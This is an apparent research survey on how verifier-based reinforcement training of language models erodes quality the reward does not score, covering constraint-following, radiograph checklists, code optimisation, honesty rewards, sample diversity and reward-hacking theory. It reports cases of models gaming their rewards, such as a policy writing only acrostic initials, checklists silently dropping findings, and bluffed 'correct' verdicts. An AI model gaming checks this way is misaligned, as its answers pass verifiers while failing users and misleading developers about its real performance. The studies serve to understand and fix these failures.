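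Most of these losses were avoidable. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues let Llama write freely and then asked it to rewrite its answer without the banned item, the rewrite kept 96% of the original length, compared with 49% when Llama was given the restriction from the start. For Qwen, the same method raised the figure only from 13% to 59%, so part of its loss may be a real limit on what it can write. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning teaches a narrow set of templates for good answers, and that a model gives a minimal answer when a restriction blocks those templates.

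This weakens the comparison of frontier models with and without constraints, because a large drop could come from instruction tuning, a constraint reward, or both. The OLMo pairs are less affected because both checkpoints in a pair had already been instruction-tuned and were tested under the same constraints, so the difference between them arose in the RLVR stage. OLMo 3 7B Instruct, one of the seven models, lost 37.7%, but it is unknown how much of that loss came from reinforcement training because its DPO checkpoint was not given the same test.

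Pyatkin and colleagues looked for a similar conflict in 2025, before most of these models existed. They measured how each model's success on the IFBench constraints correlated with GPT-4.1's ratings of its answers, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a Gemini model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Tülu 3 70B. The correlation was most positive for Tülu 3 and most negative for Qwen2.5, which they took as a sign that Qwen2.5 favoured the constraint over the request. The Tülu 3 family introduced constraint rewards, so a released model can have had such training without showing the conflict. Annotators checked each IFBench prompt against its constraint, so outright contradictions are unlikely to have caused the drops on that benchmark, though some of its constraints still make it hard to write a good answer.

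### A corporate model in training

The most detailed account from industry is *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026). It describes how T-Tech, a Russian company that runs language models on its own servers for more than 200 internal applications, replaced many of those models with a single one based on Qwen3-32B. Instruction-following and formatting errors made up 37.9% of the failures in T-Tech's production traffic, so the team trained a separate version of the model on constraints and later merged it with two others.

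The team took 54 hand-written constraint types from IFEval, IFBench and AutoIF (an earlier method for generating checkable instructions), translated them into Russian, and used language models to expand them to about 43,000, each with its own verifiers. It added these to existing requests and had 26,000 training examples after filtering. In 16,000 of them, the constraint was in the system prompt, where a developer puts standing instructions, and in the rest it was in the user's message.

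After supervised training on these examples, the team tried DPO. Answers became about 1.5 times as long, but compliance did not improve. Under strict scoring on a Russian version of IFEval, the 8B model used for these trials satisfied 76.5% of constraints before DPO and 75.0% after.

The team then switched to GRPO with a reward from the verifiers. The average reward rose quickly, and this time the average length fell sharply. In one example, the system prompt required an acrostic spelling "EXAMPLE". The user asked how many people in a sample of 250 Americans would be expected to have allergies, given that one in five do. The policy wrote only the seven letters, one per line. It did not give the answer, 50, which would have fit easily in a seven-line acrostic.

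The same prompts and verifiers therefore lengthened answers under one training method and emptied them under another. The team's work on general conversation shows that the reward matters too. In that work, the team used GRPO with a learned reward model that favoured long answers, and the policy began to generate extra questions and answer them.

To repair the constraint training, the team tried a stronger KL penalty, penalties on length, and a penalty from a judge model. It settled on a reward model that corrects the verifier's score, adapting a formula from Pyatkin and colleagues:

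$$R = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > \alpha_x \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le \alpha_x \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

$V$ is the verifier reward, $S$ is the reward model's score for the response, and $\alpha_x$ is a threshold for the prompt $x$. The team set the threshold at the average score of eight responses to the same prompt from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. If a pass is worth 1, an acrostic that answers the question well enough now earns 2, while a response with only the initials earns 0.5.

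With this reward, the 8B model satisfied 80.2% of constraints, compared with 79.4% for a length penalty and 76.4% for the judge. These figures measure compliance, so they do not show whether the missing content came back. The 32B constraint model's results give a better idea of that. Compared with the supervised checkpoint, its score rose from 92.45 to 94.88 on a public set of difficult Russian requests but fell from 66.00 to 64.34 on requests from the company's own traffic, which is a modest loss at most and far from a collapse into initials.

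The merged model now serves 116 million requests a month. It scores 69.57 on the company's requests, compared with 59.49 for the original Qwen3-32B. The team caught and corrected the intermediate policy that wrote bare initials, so the case shows the failure arising in an industrial training pipeline but not reaching users.

### What a constraint score leaves out

T-Tech's team noticed the problem because it checked the length and content of the answers as well as the reward. People who compare released models often see only a constraint score. Artificial Analysis, a widely used model comparison site, measures instruction following only by constraint satisfaction on IFBench. Yoon and colleagues found the same practice, which they call an evaluation blind spot, in several technical reports on frontier models.

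On such a leaderboard, the 32B OLMo Think model appears to improve steadily, from 34.4 to 47.6 to 68.1, while its AlpacaEval score falls at each step. A developer choosing between frontier models by IFBench score would tend to pick the ones whose answers get worse by the most when a user adds a constraint. The ranking also gives laboratories a reason to train harder on constraints but no reason to check how else the answers change.

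Publishing a quality rating next to each constraint score would expose the worst cases, such as a bare list of digits. It could still miss moderate losses if the judge reads each response on its own, because a short answer can be accurate and well written, and a judge that hasn't seen the longer version has little basis for noticing what is missing. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rate Llama 3.1 8B's answers one at a time, the restrictions appeared to lower quality by 3.5%. When the same judge saw the restricted and unrestricted answers together, the loss was 23.4%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first averages four criteria and the second covers only comprehensiveness, on which a judge may be harsher when a fuller answer is beside it. Ten human raters, who also saw the answers in pairs, put the loss in comprehensiveness at 27.0%.

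## What else is lost besides length?

Word counts and quality ratings show that answers have got worse, but not what is missing from them. Researchers can identify the missing parts more easily when someone has defined in advance what a full answer contains, or when they can compare many responses to the same prompt.

### Findings left off a checklist

In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking* (2026), Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues trained a model to fill in a checklist of 12 possible findings, such as a fracture or a pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). A checklist like this makes omissions easy to count.

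A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, generates the checklist from a chest radiograph. Each entry records whether a finding is present and on which side, with a short note. A second model, the judge, receives the checklist and one sentence from a report, such as "No pleural effusion", but not the image. It outputs a verdict on whether the checklist supports the sentence. The reward is 1 if the verdict agrees with a label that software extracted from the original report, and 0 if not. GRPO then updates the first model, while the judge stays frozen.

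The writer is instructed to list all 12 findings, but during training, a program adds any missing findings and marks them absent before the judge reads the checklist. Leaving a finding out therefore gets the same reward as listing it as absent with no note.

The number of findings drifted under this reward. The main model, Qwen3-VL-8B, listed 10.4 on average before training. Three runs that differed only in their random seed ended at 7.6, 10.7 and 11.9. In the run that ended at 7.6, 30% of the checklists had a single entry. The team also trained another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, once with the same recipe. It listed 2.2 findings before training and exactly one afterwards, the one it marked as present. Two of the four runs became more complete, so a reward that ignores omissions does not always cause them, but it does nothing to prevent them.

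Whether a missing entry matters depends on how the reader interprets it. A checklist with only the positive findings would lose very little if every reader took "not listed" to mean "absent". Radiologists, however, consider an absence documented only when the report includes a statement such as "no pleural effusion". Language models share no convention for missing entries. Vosoughi and colleagues gave the saved checklists to eight judge models and examined their verdicts on correct negative sentences about findings that a checklist had left out. Gemma-3-4B accepted 1% of these sentences, Phi-4-mini accepted 97%, and the judge used in training accepted 64%.

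When that judge read the checklists without the added entries, it also rejected more correct sentences after training than before. Its false alarm rate rose by 21.1 percentage points for the run that listed 7.6 findings, 10.5 points for the run that listed 10.7, and 4.2 points for the run that listed 11.9. Three runs are too few to establish a trend, but the rise was smaller for runs that listed more findings, as one would expect if omissions caused part of it.

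The writers had still learned something about radiographs. The team tested them on pairs of images whose labels agree on every finding except the one in the sentence, and scored the share of pairs with two right verdicts minus the share with two wrong ones. When a simple program reached the verdicts by looking up the relevant entry, again treating a missing entry as an absent finding, the average gain on new patients was 12.6 points. That figure alone would give a developer no reason to suspect that one writer had begun to leave out a third of the list.

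The team then added a charge for omissions:

$$R = \max\left(0,\; v - 0.25\,\frac{m}{12}\right)$$

Here $v$ is the original reward of 1 or 0, and $m$ is the number of findings left out. A checklist with a single entry loses about 0.23 when the verdict is right. This penalty is a small part of the reward, but when two checklists for the same image both lead to the right verdict, the more complete one now scores higher.

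With the penalty, all three new runs of the main model listed all 12 findings on every checklist. The training judge's false alarms rose 5.5 points less than in the matching runs without the penalty. But that judge, a second judge and the simple program all detected no change in how well the checklists distinguished the paired images. Some of the restored entries were wrong. In one run, the model marked a finding as present on 69 of 149 images whose reports recorded it as absent, compared with 42 in the matching run without the penalty. The team did not try the penalty on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model whose checklists had shrunk to one entry.

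A reward can restore items that a program can count without improving their quality. An early version of the reward, which gave zero to any checklist that failed a strict format check, had also produced complete lists without better readings. The model learned to list all 12 findings, but the number it marked as present stayed between 4.6 and 4.9, and the team detected no change in the verdicts.

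### Structure stripped from programs

The radiograph reward did not penalize omission, and a reward for speed can actively encourage it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained models on competitive-programming problems. Their best runs gave credit only to programs that were both correct and fast compared with human solutions. In these runs, 50.4% of the programs written by CWM 32B, a code model from Meta, were correct and in the faster half of the human ranking, compared with 30.7% after ordinary training on correctness.

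When the team tested the models on LiveCodeBench, another set of problems, it noticed that they tended to drop class wrappers, method dispatch (code that routes a call to the right function) and unused parts of an interface. The training check accepted competition programs that simply read input and print a result. But some test software calls a named method inside a class, and if the class is missing, there is nothing to call, even if the calculation is right. A wrapper also takes a little time to run, so a reward for speed favours leaving it out.

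The evidence for this loss is thin. Chambon and colleagues mention it among their limitations but give no count. They also suggest another possible cause for the Qwen models, the lack of instruction-following examples in their supervised training. To keep the habit from distorting their results, they tested LiveCodeBench programs by input and output only.

A missing wrapper does no harm to someone who runs the program as a stand-alone script, but it matters once other code depends on the interface. Much of what the speed reward removed was waste that a user who asked for fast code would want gone. The team had OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B compare the fastest programs from CWM 32B with and without speed training and classify why one was faster. In 47% of the pairs it could classify, the speed-trained model's program was faster because of quicker input and output, and in 34% because of small savings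 such as building fewer intermediate objects or ending a loop early.

The same study shows that a model can also lose a much more important property, correctness, when the reward stops requiring it. With a reward for speed alone, Qwen 2.5 7B no longer produced any correct programs. When speed and correctness were rewarded separately, so that a fast but wrong program still received some reward, 35.8% of the model's programs were correct. When a program had to pass both tests to receive any reward, 46.2% were correct.

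### Refusals to guess

A right-or-wrong reward can also train a model to guess instead of answering "I don't know". In a typical maths reward, a correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore scores 0.05 on average, which is more than the score for declining to answer. Adding a hedge such as "I am not certain, but" does not change the score if the verifier checks only the final number.

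The obvious repair is to pay something for "I don't know", but the amount matters. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, work out where the balance tips. Suppose a reward pays $b$ for an answer that nobody checks and $r$ for an answer that a checker confirms, and the model's attempts at the second kind succeed with probability $p$. An attempt is then worth $pr$ on average. Under GRPO, attempts therefore become more common if

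$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

and the unchecked answer takes over if the ratio is below 1.

In one of their experiments, on grade-school maths, "I don't know" is the unchecked answer. The starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was right on 70.1% of the training problems when it answered, so with $r = 1$ the tipping point is a reward of about 0.70 for declining. Ideally, a model would decline only the problems on which its chance of success was below the reward for declining. That reward was meant to restore caution, but when it was high enough, every run ended up answering at most a fifth of the test problems, although the starting model could solve most of them.

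Their experiments on code reverse the roles, making the unchecked answer a bluff. The model has to say whether a Python function is correct. If it says that the function is buggy, it must supply an input on which the function fails, and software tests that input. If it says that the function is correct, it receives the reward $b$ without a check, because tests cannot prove that a function has no bugs. One function was supposed to calculate a term of an arithmetic sequence but used n − 2 where it needed n − 1. For a sequence that starts at 1 and goes up by 2, the fifth term is 9 but the function returns 7, which proves the bug. Before reinforcement training, the model's most likely response was that the function was correct, though three of its eight sampled responses had a valid counterexample. Whether training makes responses with valid counterexamples more or less common depends largely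 on the rewards for the two verdicts.

No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed in the seven conditions Bottman and Oblomkov tested, which covered the maths task, two code models and a set of logic puzzles. Some runs below the simple threshold also avoided collapse, because $p$ can change. The checker rewards valid counterexamples and proofs, so the model gets better at them, and the ratio may pass 1 before bluffs replace the attempts. On one set of logic puzzles with a starting ratio of 0.95, the share of honest verdicts fell in all four runs and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. When the team repeated the experiment but rewarded attempts at random, at the same average rate and regardless of quality, all four runs collapsed.

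The full condition in the paper is $\tilde{p}r/b > 1 + \kappa$, where $\tilde{p}$ is the success rate on problems where the model still gives both verdicts. The term $\kappa$ accounts for a side effect of training on correct programs, where rewarding the verdict "correct" also makes it more likely on buggy programs. This effect weakens as the answers on correct programs settle, so a run just above the threshold can first move towards bluffing and then recover. Training on buggy programs also affects the verdicts on correct ones. At a ratio of 3, two code models labeled about half of the correct programs buggy, so raising the reward for the honest verdict stops helping at some point.

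When either verdict can be supported by a proof, training can reward only valid proofs. Models trained this way on the logic puzzles gave the honest verdict 90% to 99.5% of the time. The puzzles also show that a model can bluff without having lost the relevant knowledge. After one model had collapsed, a simple classifier fitted to its internal activations before the reinforcement training could still identify the true verdict.

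Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately built the loophole into the puzzle reward, so their results show when bluffing is the winning strategy, but not how many production rewards have a similar loophole. They also measure only the model's verdicts, which don't show whether its stated confidence still matches its accuracy after RLVR.

### Fewer ways to succeed

A policy can still give a complete and honest response after losing most of the other good responses it used to give. Researchers detect this loss by sampling the same prompt many times. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 responses per prompt and calculated two scores. Pass@1 is the average share of responses that pass the verifier, which estimates how often a single response would pass. Best@32 is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 32 responses passes.

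Pass@1 and best@32 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a policy passes half the time on each of three prompts, so its pass@1 is 50% and its best@32 is practically 100%. If after training it always passes on two of them and never on the third, pass@1 rises and best@32 falls, both to 67%.

Wei and colleagues found this pattern after training two models on maths problems with a verifier that checked only the final answer. Although the training did not reward following constraints, it changed how the models responded to prompts with constraints. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

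| Benchmark | Model | Pass@1 | Best@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Qwen3-8B-Base | +6.5 | −9.8 |
| IFEval | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +7.9 | −11.4 |
| IFBench | Qwen3-8B-Base | +3.2 | −6.7 |
| IFBench | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +1.6 | −3.7 |

Some prompts that had produced a mixture of passes and failures now produced 32 passes out of 32 responses, and others produced none. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact sizes of the changes are uncertain, but their direction is the same in all four rows.

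On average, this trade benefits users who ask only once, since a single response is now more likely to pass. It hurts users whose prompts now always fail, because asking again no longer helps them. It also hurts developers who generate many responses and keep the best one, or who want to train the model further.

### Why the opening words matter

A language model writes one token at a time and conditions each on everything before it, so the first words strongly influence what kind of response follows. "Alright" tends to introduce a worked solution, while "Answer" tends to introduce a bare result. Wei and colleagues fed the same texts to the models before and after training and measured how much their next-token predictions differed at each position. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The first token had the highest average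 divergence for every combination of model, training task and benchmark. For the maths-trained Qwen3 model on IFEval prompts, it was 23.7 times the average in the interior of the response.

Later in the response, the trained models mostly chose among options that the original model already favoured. Even at the 10% of positions where the predictions had changed most, between 89.3% and 99.4% of the trained models' top choices had been among the original model's top three. Training can therefore redirect a whole response by making one opening dominant, without much change in how the model continues. For example, if a maths-trained model nearly always begins with "Alright", it will fail a prompt that requires the entire output in JSON, however often it is sampled.

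This plausibly explains the IFEval result, but the team directly tested openings in the opposite case, where a model trained on constraints attempts maths. Constraint training made "Answer" the most likely first token on problems from AIME, the mathematics competition. The original models had given the new top token an average probability of 1.9% (Qwen3) and 0.4% (Qwen2.5-Math). As direct answers replaced worked steps, the share of AIME problems that the policy solved at least once fell at every sample count from 4 to 32.

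The researchers then forced the trained models to begin their answers either as the original models would have or with a step-by-step opening. Both models solved more problems at least once in 32 attempts, which suggests that they had kept much of their ability but had stopped choosing openings that led to correct solutions. In the reverse test, forcing a direct-answer opening on the original models hurt Qwen3 but not Qwen2.5-Math, so the choice of opening does not fully explain the loss.

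Missing steps are harmless when a user only wants a number and the number is right, but they matter for later maths training, because GRPO needs prompts that produce a mixture of passes and failures. At the end of the constraint training, 33.6% of the maths prompts still produced such a mixture. After 20 steps of maths training, only 1.6% did. The policy then solved 47.7% of the prompts every time and never solved 50.8%, which left almost no prompts useful for further training.

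### How group sampling misses rare answers

GRPO can reinforce a good answer directly only if the answer turns up in the group. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a rare kind of correct answer misses out. Let $\mu$ be the probability that a rollout is correct, $\tau$ the probability that it is correct and of the rare kind, and $N$ the group size. The probability that a group produces an update but contains no rare correct answer is

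$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N$$

The first term is the chance that no rollout is of the rare kind. The other two remove the groups where all rollouts pass or all fail.

Suppose half of a policy's answers to the kettle prompt contain no commas, but only 5% of its answers are full explanations without commas. The chance of an update from a group that contains none of these full explanations is 45% with groups of two, 66% with groups of eight, and 19% with groups of 32. Very small groups often produce no update, and large ones usually include the rare answer, so the risk is greatest at the sizes in between, which many developers use to save computing power.

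A correct response that isn't sampled usually becomes less likely. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so an update that makes the sampled passes more likely must make other responses less likely, and these can include correct ones that weren't sampled. The total probability of passing can therefore go up while rare good answers become rarer.

Plyusov and colleagues at T-Tech trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths with several group sizes. Their pass@256 measure is like best@32, but with 256 attempts per problem.

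| Group size | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 10.9 | 70.5 |
| 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 |
| 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 |
| 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 |
| 8, with F-GRPO | 38.6 | 70.3 |

Pass@256 is lowest at a group size of eight, roughly as the formula predicts. F-GRPO, the team's remedy, multiplies each advantage by $(1 - X/N)^\gamma$, where $X$ is the number of correct rollouts in the group of $N$ and $\gamma$ is usually 0.5. If seven out of eight rollouts pass, the update shrinks to about 35% of its normal size. If only one passes, it keeps about 94%. Training therefore does less to reinforce what the policy already does well. At a group size of eight, F-GRPO recovered most of the lost pass@256 and slightly improved pass@1.

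Performance also fell on tasks outside the training data. On other benchmarks, including IFEval, average pass@256 dropped from 70.7 before training to 55.9 with ordinary GRPO at a group size of eight. With F-GRPO it was 63.3, still below the score before training. Wei and colleagues also found that best@32 on constraint prompts dropped after maths training.

A fall in pass@256 does not by itself prove that a model has fewer kinds of good answer. Plyusov and colleagues also trained models on mazes with only one accepted sequence of moves, and the score could still fall during training because the models could no longer solve some mazes. The maths solutions provide more direct evidence. GPT-5.1 rated how much the strategies for the same problem differed, and F-GRPO's solutions were more varied than ordinary GRPO's on all four benchmarks it judged.

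The narrowing in the range of solutions may not be permanent. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that studies that find a shrinking range and studies that find a growing one can both be right, because they describe different stages of the same process. In its analysis, the expected change to a token's score is proportional to the token's current probability. The score of a good but rare token therefore changes very little at first, though longer training might eventually make that token more likely.

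## Why does quality that nobody scores get worse?

In most of the experiments above, properties that the reward ignored got worse, even though the reward put no direct pressure on them. Part of the reason is that answers that pass a check tend to differ from answers that fail it in ways the check doesn't measure. This statistical effect would occur even with a perfect training algorithm, but it can't account for all the content lost in real training.

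### The best policy under a KL penalty

The RLVR objective pays for passes and charges for moving away from the reference policy. It has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{v(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $x$ is the whole prompt, constraint included, and $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof, which rewrites the objective as

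$$\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*\big]$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy being trained. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when the policy equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this formula as an update of beliefs. The reference policy is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the evidence counts. Suppose a pass is worth 1, a failure 0, and the reference policy passes 5% of the time. The formula multiplies the probability of every passing response by $e^{1/\beta}$ and then rescales. At $\beta = 1$ the factor is 2.7, and the best policy passes about 12.5% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 22,000, and the best policy passes 99.9% of the time. Yoon and colleagues trained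 at $\beta = 0.001$. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly describes a weak penalty as treating the reward as close to certain truth, and a strong one as making only a modest update.

As $\beta$ shrinks, the failing responses vanish and the best policy approaches the reference policy conditioned on passing:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\to\; \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,v(x,y)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{pass} \mid x)}$$

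You can sample from this distribution without reinforcement learning by prompting the original model repeatedly and keeping the first response that passes. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never curse. Texts with curses get zero probability, and all other texts keep the same probabilities relative to each other.

If a developer removes the penalty, the objective no longer has a single best policy. Any policy that gives only passing responses earns the maximum reward, even one that gives the same four words about kettles every time. Korbak and colleagues call the general problem distribution collapse, and note that it does not depend on a faulty reward. Even if the reward measured human preferences perfectly, an optimal policy without the penalty would put all its probability on the top-scoring text or texts.

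### Passing answers are shorter answers

Conditioning on a pass can greatly change the overall mixture of responses, even though it leaves the proportions among passing responses unchanged.

Suppose that each token in an answer has a 0.01 chance of breaking some rule, independently of the others. A short answer of 50 tokens passes with probability $0.99^{50}$, or 60.5%, and a long answer of 300 tokens with probability $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%. Before training, 20% of the policy's answers are short and 80% are long, so short passing answers make up 0.20 × 0.605 = 12.1% of all answers and long passing answers make up 0.80 × 0.049 = 3.9%. If training eliminates the failing answers and changes nothing else, the share of short answers rises from 20% to 12.1 / (12.1 + 3.9), or about 76%, and the average length falls from 250 tokens to 111.

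The effect depends heavily on how hard the rule is:

| Chance that a token breaks the rule | 50-token answers that pass | 300-token answers that pass | Short answers among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 95.1% | 74.1% | 24% |
| 0.01 | 60.5% | 4.9% | 76% |
| 0.02 | 36.4% | 0.2% | 98% |

This fits what Yoon and colleagues found on IFBench, where responses shrank most on word-level constraints, which the untrained models had struggled with most. The effect is weaker than it would be if mistakes were independent, because a model that has avoided commas for ten sentences will probably avoid them in the eleventh.

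The same reasoning covers any property, not only length. Let $q$ be some measure of an answer that the reward ignores. Then conditioning changes its average by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[q \mid \text{pass}] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[q] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(q, v)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{pass})}$$

where the covariance is negative if, in the original model's answers, high values of $q$ tend to go with failure. If a judge would give the long answers in the example an 8 and the short ones a 3, average quality falls from 7.0 to 4.2. If quality had nothing to do with passing, it would stay put, and if careful answers passed more often, it would rise. So an unscored quality gets worse when, in the original model, it makes a pass less likely. Much optional content does, because every further sentence is another chance to use a comma.

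The reward for the radiograph checklists favoured neither full lists nor short ones, so it had little or no covariance with list length. Some runs drifted towards fuller lists and others towards shorter ones.

A constraint such as "at least 200 words" reverses the effect on length, since no 50-token answer can pass it, but it does not protect the content. Suppose a prompt combines a minimum length with the 0.01 rule, and 1% of the policy's 300-token answers are just one safe phrase repeated, which never breaks the rule. The other 99% are real answers and pass 4.9% of the time. Padding then makes up 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.049), or 17%, of the passing answers. The flower-shop answer, with its five required words in bold and no algebra, is what one would expect after many rounds of this selection.

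### The term that the verifier reward omits

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to describe what a good constrained answer is in the first place. Let $x$ now stand for the request alone and $c$ for the constraint. Then

$$P(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; P(y \mid x) \times P(c \mid x, y)$$

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the factor it hides is the same for every response. A response is therefore a good candidate if it scores well on the sum

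$$\log P(c \mid x, y) + \log P(y \mid x)$$

The left-hand term measures whether the response meets the constraint, and the verifier reward serves as its proxy. The right-hand term measures how likely the response would be if the user had made the request without the constraint, and nothing in the verifier reward corresponds to it. "Boil vinegar then rinse" scores perfectly on the left-hand term and badly on the right-hand term, because a model asked only how to descale a kettle almost never answers in four words.

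A KL penalty only partly protects quality that the reward doesn't score. It keeps the policy close to what the original model writes when given both the request and the constraint, and the original model may already answer constrained prompts badly. The penalty's weight is also usually very small.

Restoring the missing term in the decomposition rules out answers that would be bizarre without the constraint, such as "config", but it does not guarantee full ones. With an exact verifier, the probability that a response meets the constraint is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so the ideal distribution is again a filtered one, made up of the model's ordinary answers to the request that happen to pass. If 20% of the ordinary answers were short, 76% of those that pass would again be short. Likelihood is also an imperfect measure of quality, since repetitive text is easy to predict.

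### Training goes further than conditioning

For any value of $\beta$, the formula for the best policy multiplies the probability of every passing response to a prompt by the same factor. Passing responses should therefore become more common, but they should be no worse on average than before. Yet in Yoon and colleagues' results, quality fell by 1.26 points on the prompts that their models passed both before and after training. Conditioning each prompt's responses on passing cannot produce that drop, so training must have caused it in some other way.

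According to Korbak and colleagues, such training can fail in two ways. The target distribution may be wrong, or the policy may not reach it. A verifier reward that ignores content sets a poor target, and the 1.26 points suggest that the policy also failed to reach it.

Training can miss the exact conditioned distribution for several reasons. Korbak and colleagues note that there may be no setting of the model's parameters that produces it. Because every prompt updates the same parameters, the network may also learn to be brief in general, when the formula requires a separate adjustment for each prompt. That would explain why the policy in Goldstein and colleagues' run wrote short answers even when those answers failed, and why Pyatkin and colleagues' model got worse on everyday requests with no constraint. GRPO's averaging over tokens can also change answer length by itself.

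A run can also stop far short of the target. Yoon and colleagues repeated their constraint-only training of Qwen3-1.7B with penalties from 0 to 0.05. At 0.05, quality stayed at 3.98, but constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22% to 23.00%. The best policy at that setting would pass almost every time, since $e^{1/0.05}$ is about 485 million. IFBench's unfamiliar constraints may explain some of the gap, but the penalty seems mainly to have limited how far training got. *Conditioning Predictive Models* makes a similar observation about reward models, that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping once the policy has moved a given distance.

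### Indifference and competition

Researchers had general explanations for this kind of loss well before anyone trained language models on verifiers. Much of it is what *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls a negative side effect. In the paper's example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room knocks over a vase on the way. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to everything else, so the agent may cause a major disruption for a tiny advantage on the task. The paper distinguishes this from reward hacking, where an easy solution maximises the objective but defeats its purpose, as when a robot rewarded for seeing no mess switches off its own vision. By that distinction, the loss of the plug warning from a shortened kettle guide is a side effect, while putting angle brackets around the word "title" is a hack.

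Leaving a quality out of the reward does not by itself explain why it gets worse, since training could improve it as often as harm it. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be negative on average because the world already reflects human preferences, so disrupting it is more likely to do harm than good. This assumption mostly holds for text. The reference policy writes full, polite, organised answers because earlier training rewarded them, and a random departure from those habits will usually make the answers worse. The assumption fails for habits that users never wanted, such as putting a friendly introduction before a JSON file.

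*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* discusses penalising an agent for its impact, compared with what would have happened under a baseline policy. The baseline is hard to define for robots, because doing nothing can itself have effects, for example when a robot is carrying a heavy box. Language model training has a natural baseline in the reference policy, and the KL penalty is an impact penalty of this kind. The paper warns that such penalties are sensitive to how distance is measured, and KL divergence, which is based on the probability of texts, doesn't measure how much a reader loses when a sentence is dropped.

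Economists describe a stronger mechanism, in which the measured task actively draws effort away from the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics of the plan feared that teachers would give up encouraging curiosity and good writing in order to drill the skills on the test. In the model, an agent chooses how much effort to put into each of several tasks, written as a vector $t$, and the employer sees only some noisy signals of the results. Under a linear pay scheme the agent picks the efforts that maximise

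$$\alpha^{\top}\mu(t) - C(t)$$

where $\mu(t)$ is the expected value of the signals, $\alpha$ the pay attached to each signal, and $C(t)$ the agent's private cost. The crucial assumption is that the cost depends only on total effort. Higher pay for one task then pulls attention away from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the case for paying for a task gets weaker as the tasks that compete with it get harder to measure, and that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when good measures of some tasks exist.

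A language model has no private cost of effort, so the central assumption fails if read literally. The model doesn't tire, and a long answer doesn't reduce its reward unless the reward penalises length. The risk in the worked example can take the place of that cost, since every token of optional content carries a 1% chance of losing the reward. Content competes with compliance whenever it makes a violation more likely, which it barely does when the constraint is, say, a fixed closing phrase. Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, is hard to copy because a single response has to both meet the constraint and answer the request.

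*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a similar result for artificial agents. The agent's objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. The attributes share limited resources, so they cannot all increase together. If optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the agent could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise an included one, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

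They illustrate the model with a recommender system that has four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being). The squares of their values can add up to at most 100. The person's utility is the sum of the four values, which is highest, at 20, when each is 5. If the objective includes only two attributes and the others drop to zero, the agent can reach at most about 7.1 on each of those two, for a total utility of about 14.1.

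Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result depends on three assumptions, which verifier training meets only in part. The first is that attributes compete for a shared resource. A word limit is such a resource, since "at most 50 words" forces some content out whatever the training method. The second is that the objective keeps rising as its attributes rise. A pass-or-fail reward is flat once a response passes, and GRPO stops updating on a prompt when all the rollouts pass. The third is that optimisation runs to completion, which real training rarely does. This suggests that content will thin out, most of all on prompts where passes are still rare, but will not always fall to the minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss disappears if the agent must hold the unmentioned attributes fixed, because every gain on the objective is then a real gain. They admit that this is hard to arrange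 when the attributes are numerous and partly unknown, as they are in an open-ended answer.

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that choosing checks more carefully usually cannot avoid this problem. They call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if switching from some policy to another would raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward.

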